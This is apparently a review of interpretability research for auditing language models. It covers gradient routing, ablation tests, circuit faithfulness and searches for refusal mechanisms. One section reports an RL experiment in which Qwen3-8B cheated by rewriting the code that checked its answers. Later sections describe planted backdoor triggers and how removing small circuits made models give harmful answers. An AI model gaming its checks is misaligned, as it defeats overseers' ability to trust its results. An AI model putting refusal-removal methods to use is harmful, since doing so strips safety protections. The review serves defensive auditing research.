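The researchers also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed its learning about the token "California" to a single channel of the residual stream. After training, that channel aligned most closely with "California", but it also aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this spread to related material "absorption". Adding a number to the channel made the model write about California.

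Absorption matters because nobody can label all the relevant training data. A very small model shows how it can arise. Its prediction is c + m, where c is a weight in the main network and m is a weight in the module, and the right answer is always 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update adds 0.2 times the current error. Labelled examples update only m, and unlabelled examples update both. After one labelled example, m is 0.2 and the error is 0.8. An unlabelled example then adds 0.16 to each weight. If labelled and unlabelled examples keep alternating, m approaches 0.69 and c approaches 0.31. Deleting the module then removes about 69% of what the model learned, although only half the examples had labels. If the developer had instead discarded the labelled examples and trained the main network on the others, c would have approached 1, so the model would have learned the behaviour completely.

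### Routing in larger language models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the masks stricter in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They point out that Cloud and colleagues' earlier masks, which act on gradients as they pass between nodes, still let some of the routed examples update weights outside the chosen region. Their version applies the masks to the weights themselves. It also switches the region off while the model trains on examples known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

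Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. When some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, deleting the reserved region removed the model's knowledge of Spanish better than filtering the labelled text out of the training data did. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

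A model trained on Wikipedia, with a region for biology, was a harder test because an automatic classifier labeled the articles. After deleting the region, the researchers retrained the model on biology until it matched an ordinary model's performance, which took 92 million tokens. A model that had never seen the articles classified as biology needed 85 million, and one treated with RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, needed 13 million. Slow relearning is better evidence that knowledge has been removed than a bad score immediately after deletion, because a network can do badly on a subject while retaining most of what it needs to relearn it. Training with a separate region slowed the learning of everything else by 6%.

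In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added four small modules to each neuron layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the model trained on virology text, only the main network and the virology module were active. The module always learned from the text, and in the main experiment the main network learned from it half the time. Letting the main network learn from virology text weakened the separation but made the model better at virology with the module switched on.

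Like Bushnaq and colleagues, they convert a model's loss into the share of an ordinary model's training that would reach the same loss. For a removed subject, that share should be low. In a small model trained on children's stories, a removed topic scored 0.61 with routing and 0.65 when the researchers filtered the topic out of the data. In the main experiment, with 800 million parameters and labels on only half the data, the removed subjects scored 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, routing scored close to filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

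A model trained without any virology papers can still predict much of their wording from general English and biology, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge has leaked. An auditor can't tell from the score alone how much of the remaining performance is harmless. Comparison with a filtered model is more useful for supporting a claim about what the remainder can do, because it shows how well a network predicts the text without training on the subject.

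Routing can also begin after a model's main training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied it to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model earned rewards for solving arithmetic puzzles, but could also earn them by rewriting the code that checked its answers. A monitor recognised one of three kinds of cheating. The researchers froze the original weights, added two sets of neurons to every layer and let only one set learn from the attempts the monitor flagged.

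With both sets active, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts during training. Removing the set that learned from flagged attempts cut this to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Without routing, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the same set was removed. A version of the method also kept a 32-billion-parameter model from learning to cheat from examples that contained cheating. These results cover the largest models in this line of work, but they concern behaviour acquired late in training. The method would not have removed an ability that was already in the frozen weights.

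### Labels and the size of the module

Routing requires developers to decide before training which abilities an auditor will want to isolate. They can't expect a module added to a finished model to collect what the model already knows. They also need labels for at least part of the training data. This is manageable for virology, because much of the relevant text is in identifiable papers, but text that calls for social reasoning includes novels, emails, arguments and jokes. If developers labelled all of it, the module would receive so much data that it might have to be nearly as large as the model. A narrower label, such as descriptions of deliberate lies, would produce a smaller module but leave most of the ability to model other people in the rest of the model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap substantially.

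The modules are also difficult to interpret. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, each module had 49.2 million parameters, about 6% of the model's size, and nothing in the training discouraged superposition inside it. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep a sparse network interpretable at tens of millions of nonzero weights, and each module is already in that range. Someone who wants to remove virology can delete its module without understanding it. But social reasoning is useful in almost every conversation, so an auditor would have to find out how its module works and whether the model could use it to manipulate someone.

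Leo Gao's suggestion to combine routing with a sparse region is attractive because routing would provide the boundary and sparsity would make the contents easier to read. None of the experiments above tested the combination. A sparse module might be too weak to learn everything routed to it, in which case training would push the dense part of the network to learn the rest from unlabelled examples.

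### A module for social reasoning

Developers can also build the modules into the network's architecture. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided existing language models with up to 3 billion parameters into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They based this division on four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. At every layer, a small component called a router sends each token to one expert.

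Training had three stages. The experts first learned from 3,055 worked examples, in which a language model had assigned each sentence to one of the four experts. About a third of the examples were for social reasoning and covered false beliefs, irony, deceit and emotions. The router then learned from the same examples how to choose experts. In the last stage, the whole model trained on 939,000 general examples without these labels, and the experts largely kept their roles. The models performed about as well as comparable models without specialised experts.

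The router was more likely to choose the social expert for sentences that people had rated as more about someone's mental state, with a correlation of about 0.7 across a separate set of 1,000 sentences. Switching off the logic expert greatly lowered mathematics scores, while switching off the social expert raised them slightly.

This shows the mathematics tests didn't need the social expert, but an auditor also needs to know whether social reasoning survives without it. The published tests of switching off experts used mathematics and two broad collections of questions, some of which relied on several experts, but no dedicated theory-of-mind test. When AlKhamissi and colleagues searched the model for units that respond to stories about beliefs, the results pointed only weakly to the social expert. They suggest the ability may be underdeveloped in small models, or that the search was unreliable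 because it used only 10 contrast pairs.

The network's structure also gives reasons to expect leakage. Each expert began as a copy of the original model's layers, so the logic, language and world experts started with the same social knowledge as the social expert. Early layers sent most tokens to the language expert whatever the subject, so a trace of social reasoning would have to include that expert too. The social expert also contains a complete copy of every layer, which makes it about as large as the original model, so checking it instead would save no reading.

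### Specialisation without instructions

Networks sometimes separate abilities even when no labels mark those abilities in the training data. The designers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, split its early layers into two branches so that it would fit on two graphics processors. In every training run, one branch learned mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors. Chelsea Voss, Chris Olah and colleagues reported in *Branch Specialization* (2021) that branches in other image networks also divide the work into coherent groups, often in similar ways. This suggests that limiting the connections between parts of a network can be enough to make them specialise. But the specialities arise from training, so they may not match an auditor's question.

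Language models may develop a more useful division. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuits behind 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that use the same brain network in people tended to use overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that use different networks used distinct neurons. If social tasks share neurons that other tasks don't need, an auditor has reason to expect a recognisable part even in a model with no special training. But overlap is indirect evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits can look different and still work interchangeably, so distinct neurons don't prove that two tasks have separate mechanisms.

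A more basic objection to drawing a boundary around social reasoning is that working out what people think depends on too much general knowledge for a sealed-off module to do it. Predicting where a driver will go, for instance, requires knowing something about parking as well as about the driver's wishes. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) discusses this argument and notes that in a traditional computer model of such reasoning, no clear line separates the theory of mind from "the theory of parking spots".

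The objection doesn't rule out a specialised part that draws on knowledge stored elsewhere, and Han and colleagues' results are compatible with such a part. It would still be worth finding, but to know how the model will use its representation of another person, an auditor would also have to understand the information that enters the part and the components that act on its output.

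## Testing whether the located part does the work

A part of a network can look relevant because a search gave it high scores, or because developers trained it on relevant examples. Neither shows that the model depends on that part, rather than on something elsewhere in the network, to produce the behaviour. Ablation can provide evidence of this dependence, but a part can pass the usual ablation tests and still give a misleading picture of how the model works.

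### Four tests

Let m(S) be the average measure of the behaviour when the auditor ablates everything except the components in S. If M is the whole model, C the relevant part, R the remainder and ∅ the empty set, Arora and colleagues define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect part has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it.

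Suppose a network outputs the larger of two values, A and B. Both are 1 on the test prompt, and ablating a value sets it to 0. The table shows the results of four tests on two candidate parts, one with only A and one with both.

| Test | What the auditor ablates | Passing result | {A} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The remainder | The behaviour survives | Pass | Pass |
| Necessity | The part | The behaviour weakens | Fail | Pass |
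| Completeness | The part | None of the behaviour survives | Fail | Pass |
| Minimality | The remainder and any component of the part | The behaviour fails | Pass | Fail |

Neither {A} nor {A, B} passes every test, because A and B can each produce the behaviour without the other. Most searches favour {A} because they select the smallest part that reproduces the behaviour. A safety auditor should prefer {A, B}, because B could still produce the behaviour if something disabled A. Hanna and colleagues warn that a faithful circuit may be incomplete. They expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique, but they found completeness difficult to test.

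### What replaces an ablated component

Every one of these results depends on the value that the auditor puts in place of a component's normal activity.

| Replacement | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A component at zero contributes nothing | Other components may rely on its usual, non-zero value |
| Average | A blend of many inputs is neutral | The component may never take that value in normal use |
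| Value from another input | The other input lacks the information under study | Information common to both inputs stays, and wrong information may enter |

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) illustrates the problem with setting neurons to zero. Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on choosing between two capital cities, and selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This kind of comparison is the usual evidence that a group of neurons matters.

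But when Yavuz set the same neurons to the values they had taken on other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed. A typical neuron in the group had an activity of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and there is no sign that they carry information about any particular capital. An auditor who relied on zero ablation would still have included these 12 neurons.

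Replacing a component's activity with values from other inputs can cause the opposite mistake. If the component does the same thing in every conversation that involves another person, swapping its activity between two such conversations will change little. An auditor would need to compare these conversations with prompts that involve no one else.

The choice also affects the score of a fixed circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tests the published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and reports that its faithfulness was lower with values from other prompts than with averages. Faithfulness also rose as the researchers used more prompts to compute the averages.

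Good contrast pairs reduce these problems on narrow tasks, but *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that it is usually unclear how to extend such methods to other tasks. An audit of social reasoning would have to cover many kinds of conversation, so it should report results for more than one kind of replacement.

### Components that cancel

A different problem arises when the auditor ablates the whole remainder at once. Suppose a network computes

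output = a + b + c,

where a = x, b = 5x and c = −5x. The output is x. Deleting b and c together leaves it at x, so a search that prunes components will report {a} as the circuit. That circuit passes all four tests. It is sufficient, and it contains only one component. Deleting it leaves 5x − 5x = 0, so it also looks necessary and complete.

However, deleting b alone changes the output from x to −4x. An auditor who had read only a would not know that the output depends heavily on b and c staying in balance, or that an input affecting only one of them could change the output a great deal.

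The remedy is to ablate different combinations of the remainder. Let p and q be the fractions of b and c that the auditor keeps. The output is then

x + 5x(p − q).

If the auditor draws p and q at random between 0 and 1, the typical error is about 2x. The errors average to zero over many draws, so the auditor has to average their sizes instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses this idea to define an unimportant component.

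Random draws can miss rare combinations. If only one on–off setting of 20 components causes damage, random draws will hit it about once in a million attempts. An adversarial ablation searches for the most damaging combination instead. In the example with b and c, it would quickly find the combination that keeps one and deletes the other.

This difference mattered for the six-component circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues found for "The princess lost". The circuit fails under adversarial ablation. Under random ablation, it gave "her" a probability of 0.969, compared with 0.586 in the full model. A circuit that does a task much better than the full model is suspicious in itself, because it may have left out components that favour other answers.

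The ordinary test also gave a misleading result for an attention layer in the same model. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the first of the attention layers Bushnaq and colleagues examined reduced this to 0.015, so the model depends on that layer. But when they ablated everything outside their circuit and then removed the layer from the circuit too, the probability stayed close to 1. Under adversarial ablation, removing the layer reduced the probability to about 0.02, close to the result in the full model.

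An adversary can also be too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it can exploit random interference between unused components to break a circuit that is a good explanation. Their own decomposition holds up reasonably well when the adversary has 20 steps to improve its attack, but fails badly at 160. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that someone might realistically perform. That standard is sensible for editing a model but less helpful for a safety audit, where the concern is what an unusual input might do to the rest of the network.

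### A replication on weight-sparse models

Small, readable circuits can fail these stricter checks even in models trained to be interpretable. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on models trained with nearly all their weights at zero. Using two-layer models trained on simple stories, Drori confirmed the main result, that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. The circuits also looked interpretable, so Drori tested whether they matched what the models were doing.

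One test used a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned. In the real version of the task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she" and the same sentence about Leo with "he". In the nonsense version, the right answers are "when" for Rita and "is" for Leo. Pruning still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy, though it had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few, so finding a small, accurate circuit is not enough to show that the model performs the task.

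Nodes could also change their meaning after pruning. In one circuit, a node responded to questions and helped determine whether the model ended a sentence with a question mark. In the unpruned model, the same node's activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. An auditor who interpreted the node from its activity in the circuit would have described something the unpruned model doesn't do.

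Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the whole stream has size 20. Normalisation makes the signal 10/20 = 0.5. If pruning keeps only five of those nodes, their total is 0.5 before normalisation. But if the stream's size also falls to 1, the normalised signal is still 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the five nodes seem as effective as all 100. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, which is 20 in this example, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy.

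Drori also checked whether circuits gave the right answers on slightly different prompts. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match Leo. The pruning examples always used one male and one female name, so matching the first name's gender worked just as well as choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must usually have followed the first name.

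Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that performed well on the original examples. Many of them were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender. They had passed the sufficiency test by following a rule that the full model did not rely on. Fixing the layer normalisation helped in one model but worsened the problem in a smaller one.

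These results count against the pruning method more than against weight-sparse training, as Drori acknowledges. They also don't apply directly to every circuit that Gao and colleagues published, because Drori replaced ablated activity with zeros instead of averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. A reply to the post suggested that cancellation may be responsible, since with enough nodes to choose from, "you can get basically any end result you want with very few nodes".

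Published circuits in ordinary models have similar weaknesses. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three well-known circuits differed most from the full model. The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for completing Python documentation failed to match the model on their worst inputs. An average score can hide these failures, so an auditor should also report the worst cases.

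### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was removed, another partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might be expected to make a network robust to damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads across several families of models. Their measure is

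self-repair = change in the right answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

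Self-repair can occur even when the model has no backup for the removed head. Some neurons normally erase part of what an earlier head has written. If the head adds 0.5 and the neurons subtract 0.3, removing the head reduces the total by only 0.2, because the neurons no longer have anything to erase. Layer normalisation has a similar effect. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation.

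The replacement value matters here too. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small model on the tokens where it contributed most. Normalisation amplified the rest of the stream on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros. An auditor who uses zeros may therefore cause some of the self-repair that the test detects.

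In other cases the network has a real backup. GPT-2 small has heads that do little on the IOI task until someone disables the main ones, and then take over. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can still manipulate people after an intervention needs to find components like these. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the general point that a component may be important even if ablating it has no effect, and unnecessary even if patching it changes the answer, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

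Ablating components in groups can reveal such backups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Llama-3.2-1B has 528 attention heads and neuron layers, which form 139,128 pairs and about 24 million groups of three. An auditor can test all the pairs but would need a way to choose among larger groups.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour equally well, and backups are a special case of this wider problem. In networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that matched the network's behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation.

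In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI), then searched for another with a penalty for choosing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, about 4% of all the distinct edges in the two combined. Each circuit answered every test question correctly with all other edges set to zero. Removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance.

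Both circuits therefore pass the usual test of completeness, even though removing either one leaves most of the other in place. Removing the first took away only 96 of the second's edges. Either those 96 are crucial, or the thousands of other edges left in the network interfere with the second circuit's remaining edges. Either way, poor performance after an auditor removes a part doesn't prove that the remainder contains no other circuit for the task.

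Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains many mechanisms for the task and that each circuit is one valid version. Their search rewarded any set of edges that gave the right answers, as Drori's pruning did, so it may instead have assembled some circuits that the intact model doesn't use as separate mechanisms. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could find another good circuit after removing any one of the three. This weakens the case for treating any edge as essential but doesn't show which circuits the model normally uses.

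Yavuz's second experiment avoids part of this problem by leaving the rest of the model running. The questions required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had on a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, such as the country. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (such as "France" instead of "Paris") in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while changing 12 random neurons in the same way never did.

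Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz noticed this pattern only after looking at some of the results. A report that 12 neurons control an answer can therefore be true even if most of them are unnecessary.

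Different circuits can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that search methods sample from a group of equivalent circuits, which would explain the interchangeable circuits in their copying task. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the circuits for the two rules behaved differently.

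Two auditors could still reach conflicting conclusions. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the IOI circuit using thousands of combinations of published settings, including search objectives, replacement values and measures. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

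Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of these combinations, was that the behaviour came from a widely spread circuit in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it came from a small circuit in late layers. When Mahale compared only the layers of circuits of the same size, the statements still differed 27% of the time.

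These circuits also behaved differently from one another, unlike those in the copying task. A likely reason is that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale changed the search itself. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, and circuits of a given size agreed more often than random ones. But an audit requires different auditors to agree, so they should fix their settings before the search, then repeat the search with other reasonable settings.

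### How many interventions a claim requires

Even with fixed settings, an auditor can test only a sample of prompts. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a theory of how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals. One kind of claim is that at most k attention heads are enough to carry the answer to a task. He, Wu and colleagues test a set of heads by patching their activity at the last token between two prompts with different answers. The intervention succeeds if the model switches to the other prompt's answer, and the set is sufficient if this works on more than, say, 90% of prompt pairs.

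He and colleagues call a testing procedure a certificate if its chance of asserting a false claim is at most α, whatever the network is really doing. The number of interventions depends on the information distance, D*. This is the average amount of evidence that one intervention gives against the closest alternative network for which the claim would be false, if the auditor chooses the interventions as well as possible. A certificate that is sure to establish a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

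log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, the minimum is about 300.

To see where D* comes from, suppose one set of heads succeeds on a fraction p of prompt pairs and no other set passes the threshold t. The closest network that makes the claim false is one where this set succeeds on exactly t, so

D* = p log(p/t) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − t)).

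With t = 0.9 and p = 0.94, D* is about 0.01. If p is only 0.91, D* falls to about 0.0006 and the minimum rises to about 5,200 interventions. Halving the gap between p and t roughly quadruples the minimum. Establishing that a behaviour depends on two heads can therefore take far more interventions in one model than in another, even if both perform the task equally well.

The researchers tested the theory on seven chat models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and a prediction of how many interventions the audit would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. Searching for the candidate heads and running preliminary tests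 took about 8 million interventions, while all the certificates together took 340,000.

The usual practice is to measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it passes the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Sampling error is enough to explain this. If the true success rate is about 90%, an estimate from 100 prompts is typically off by three percentage points, six times the half-point gap. In 3,600 tests on similar claims, the certificates never accepted a false one.

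This substantially improves the statistics of circuit claims, and it works at a scale where auditors could use it. It makes the claims more reliable but doesn't widen their scope.

### What "k heads suffice" leaves open

To certify that k heads suffice, an auditor needs to find only one set of k heads that works. This doesn't rule out a smaller set or a different set of the same size. To show that no smaller set suffices, the auditor has to test every smaller set. He and colleagues tested all single heads with about 1,000 interventions per model, and all pairs with 100,000 to 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, they could then state the exact size of the smallest set. Several sets of that size may still work, and as sets get larger, there are soon too many candidates to check this way.

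"Suffice" also has a narrower meaning here than in the sufficiency test above. The rest of the model keeps running during the intervention, so the result shows that the chosen heads can switch the answer, but not that they could perform the task with the rest of the model ablated. In IOI, for example, other components may have identified both names before the heads chose between them. The threshold also allows exceptions. A set that works on 91% of prompt pairs may fail on the other 9% because the model uses a different mechanism for them. A certificate doesn't explain how the heads choose the answer, either.

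The result applies only to the weights the auditor tested. He and colleagues examined ten versions of Pythia-160m that differed only in the random seed used for training. All were between 91% and 99% accurate on IOI. Two versions needed only one head, four needed two, and the other four needed at least three. In one version, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% through most of training while the best single head's success rate fell from 93% to 29%. A developer who keeps training a model would therefore need to repeat the audit, even if the model's test scores haven't changed.

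If D* is 0, more interventions can't establish the claim, because another network for which it is false would give exactly the same experimental results. He et al. constructed such a pair, with identical outputs but different internal connections. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them after about 17 trials. But recording more units doesn't help if the difference appears only on inputs outside the auditor's sample. For a claim about every possible input, D* is then 0, so a certificate based on sampled prompts cannot rule out a mechanism that none of them triggers.

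## What searches for refusal mechanisms have found

Researchers have studied refusal of harmful requests more than any other safety behaviour. Refusal is a good candidate for a behaviour with its own small part of the network, because it is easy to measure and models learn most of it late in training. Several searches have found small sets of components that turn refusal on or off. However, different searches often find different components, and some of them may only pass on a signal about harm that the rest of the network computes.

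### Two circuits in the same model

In March 2026, *SafeSeek* reported searches of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B that used learned masks over attention heads and neurons. One mask is used to find a circuit that avoids harmful answers on its own, and a second is used to find a circuit whose removal makes the model give them. The table shows the results for Llama. The familiar prompts come from the dataset used in the search, and the unfamiliar ones come from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents.

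| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Heads | Neurons | Harmful answers, familiar prompts | Harmful answers, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | all | all | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| First circuit alone | 0.32% kept | 1.38% kept | 0% | 0% |
| Model without the second circuit | 3.03% removed | 0.79% removed | 96.9% | 81.5% |

Both pairs of percentages therefore describe Llama. The paper treats the two circuits as one, but they can't be the same, because the second has more than nine times as many heads and just over half as many neurons. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit that works alone has 0.87% of the heads and 9.10% of the neurons. Even the smaller share of neurons in Llama is more than 6,000 by the usual count, which is a lot to examine.

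Removing the second circuit modestly reduced Llama's general ability. Its score fell from 69.7% to 64.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 70.5% to 67.6% on school mathematics. In Qwen, removal raised the rate of harmful answers on familiar prompts to about 99%, while the MMLU score fell only from 77.1% to 74.9%.

The removal results are better evidence than the results for the isolated circuit. A model has to write coherent text to give a harmful answer, so a 96.9% rate of harmful answers shows that most of its abilities survived. A rate of 0% could mean that the isolated circuit refuses, but a circuit that produced nonsense would get the same score. *SafeSeek* acknowledges this problem in a failed version of its method, where the rate was 0% because the model had collapsed in general.

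The same method can find behaviour that researchers have planted. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama to refuse any request containing a certain nonsense phrase. After they removed 0.42% of its neurons, the phrase triggered refusals on 0.4% of unfamiliar prompts, down from 100%. In another test, a poetic writing style made the model misclassify news stories. After the circuit for that behaviour was removed, the style still worked as a trigger on 30% of unfamiliar prompts, so a small circuit may be harder to isolate completely when the trigger is a style instead of a fixed phrase.

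### From detecting harm to refusing

A list of important components doesn't explain how they work together. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, September 2026) proposes an explanation that divides refusal into three stages. The study used six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" and "model".

1. Detection heads, mostly in early and middle layers, direct more attention to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement.
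2. Safety neurons strengthen a refusal signal in the residual stream. The researchers define this signal as the difference between the model's average activity while it answers harmful prompts and while it answers harmless ones.
3. Refusal heads add to the same signal as the model writes its answer.

The researchers selected the top 3% of heads for each role and the top 1% of neurons. They chose these percentages in advance, so the percentages don't measure how large the mechanism is.

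To test the connection between the stages, they copied the detection heads' output from a harmless prompt into the run on the matching harmful prompt, and did the reverse. Suppose the refusal heads contribute 10 to the signal on the harmful prompt and 4 on the harmless one. If the first swap lowers the contribution from 10 to 8.2, it accounts for 30% of the 6-point gap. The table gives these percentages, along with the share of safe answers to jailbreak prompts before and after removing the top-ranked safety components.

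| Model | Gap explained, harmless into harmful | Gap explained, harmful into harmless | Safe answers, full model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | 75% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | 54% | 40% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | 51% | 14% | 0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | 29% | 7% | 0% |
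| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | 55% | 19% | 9% |

In five of the models, the swaps show that detection heads influence refusal heads. But replacing the detection heads' output on a harmful prompt removes only a fifth to a third of the gap, so most of the signal must reach the refusal heads in some other way. In Llama-3, the same replacement has almost no effect, yet removing 1% of the safety components nearly eliminates safe answers. Its refusals clearly depend on some of these components, but the three-stage account doesn't explain how harmful prompts activate them.

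Chu and colleagues found that Llama-2 refused 69% of a sample of harmless prompts that look harmful. On these prompts, its detection heads had an average signal of 0.017, compared with 0.020 on ordinary harmless prompts and 0.065 on harmful ones. The signal from its refusal heads was also no higher than on ordinary harmless prompts. The heads they located therefore don't seem to explain these refusals, and an auditor who examined only those heads would probably not have predicted them.

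### An audit of the selection methods

Each of these searches uses a score to decide which components matter. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) audits seven scoring methods. Its components are individual rows of weight matrices, and each row holds the weights that produce one of the matrix's outputs.

They first tested the scores on ordinary text prediction in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Removing the rows that a good score ranks lowest should do little damage. They also compared each method's ranking from 8 texts with its ranking from 128, since researchers often take a stable ranking as a sign of reliability. The table shows five of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

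| Scoring method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size times activity | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activity | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

The two methods with the most stable rankings performed worst by far. Removing the rows they ranked least important made Llama-3.1 do worse than guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The other three methods, which trace each row's influence on the output, did much better.

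Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that make a model more likely to comply with harmful prompts but not with matched harmless ones. Removing the right rows should make the model refuse more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the rows selected by the three influence-based methods raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Removing the rows selected by average activity lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

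The researchers also removed the same number of random rows from each layer. The model refused 81% of hateful requests when they removed the rows chosen by relevance propagation, compared with 27% when they removed random rows. This is good evidence that the method finds specific rows and not only the right layers.

Even the successful edits had side effects that the first checks did not detect. The models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before and rarely refused the matched harmless prompts. But they refused between 57% and 88% of a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 30% before the edits. The edits for hate and crime also reduced accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points. The selected rows were therefore less specific to harmful requests than they had seemed.

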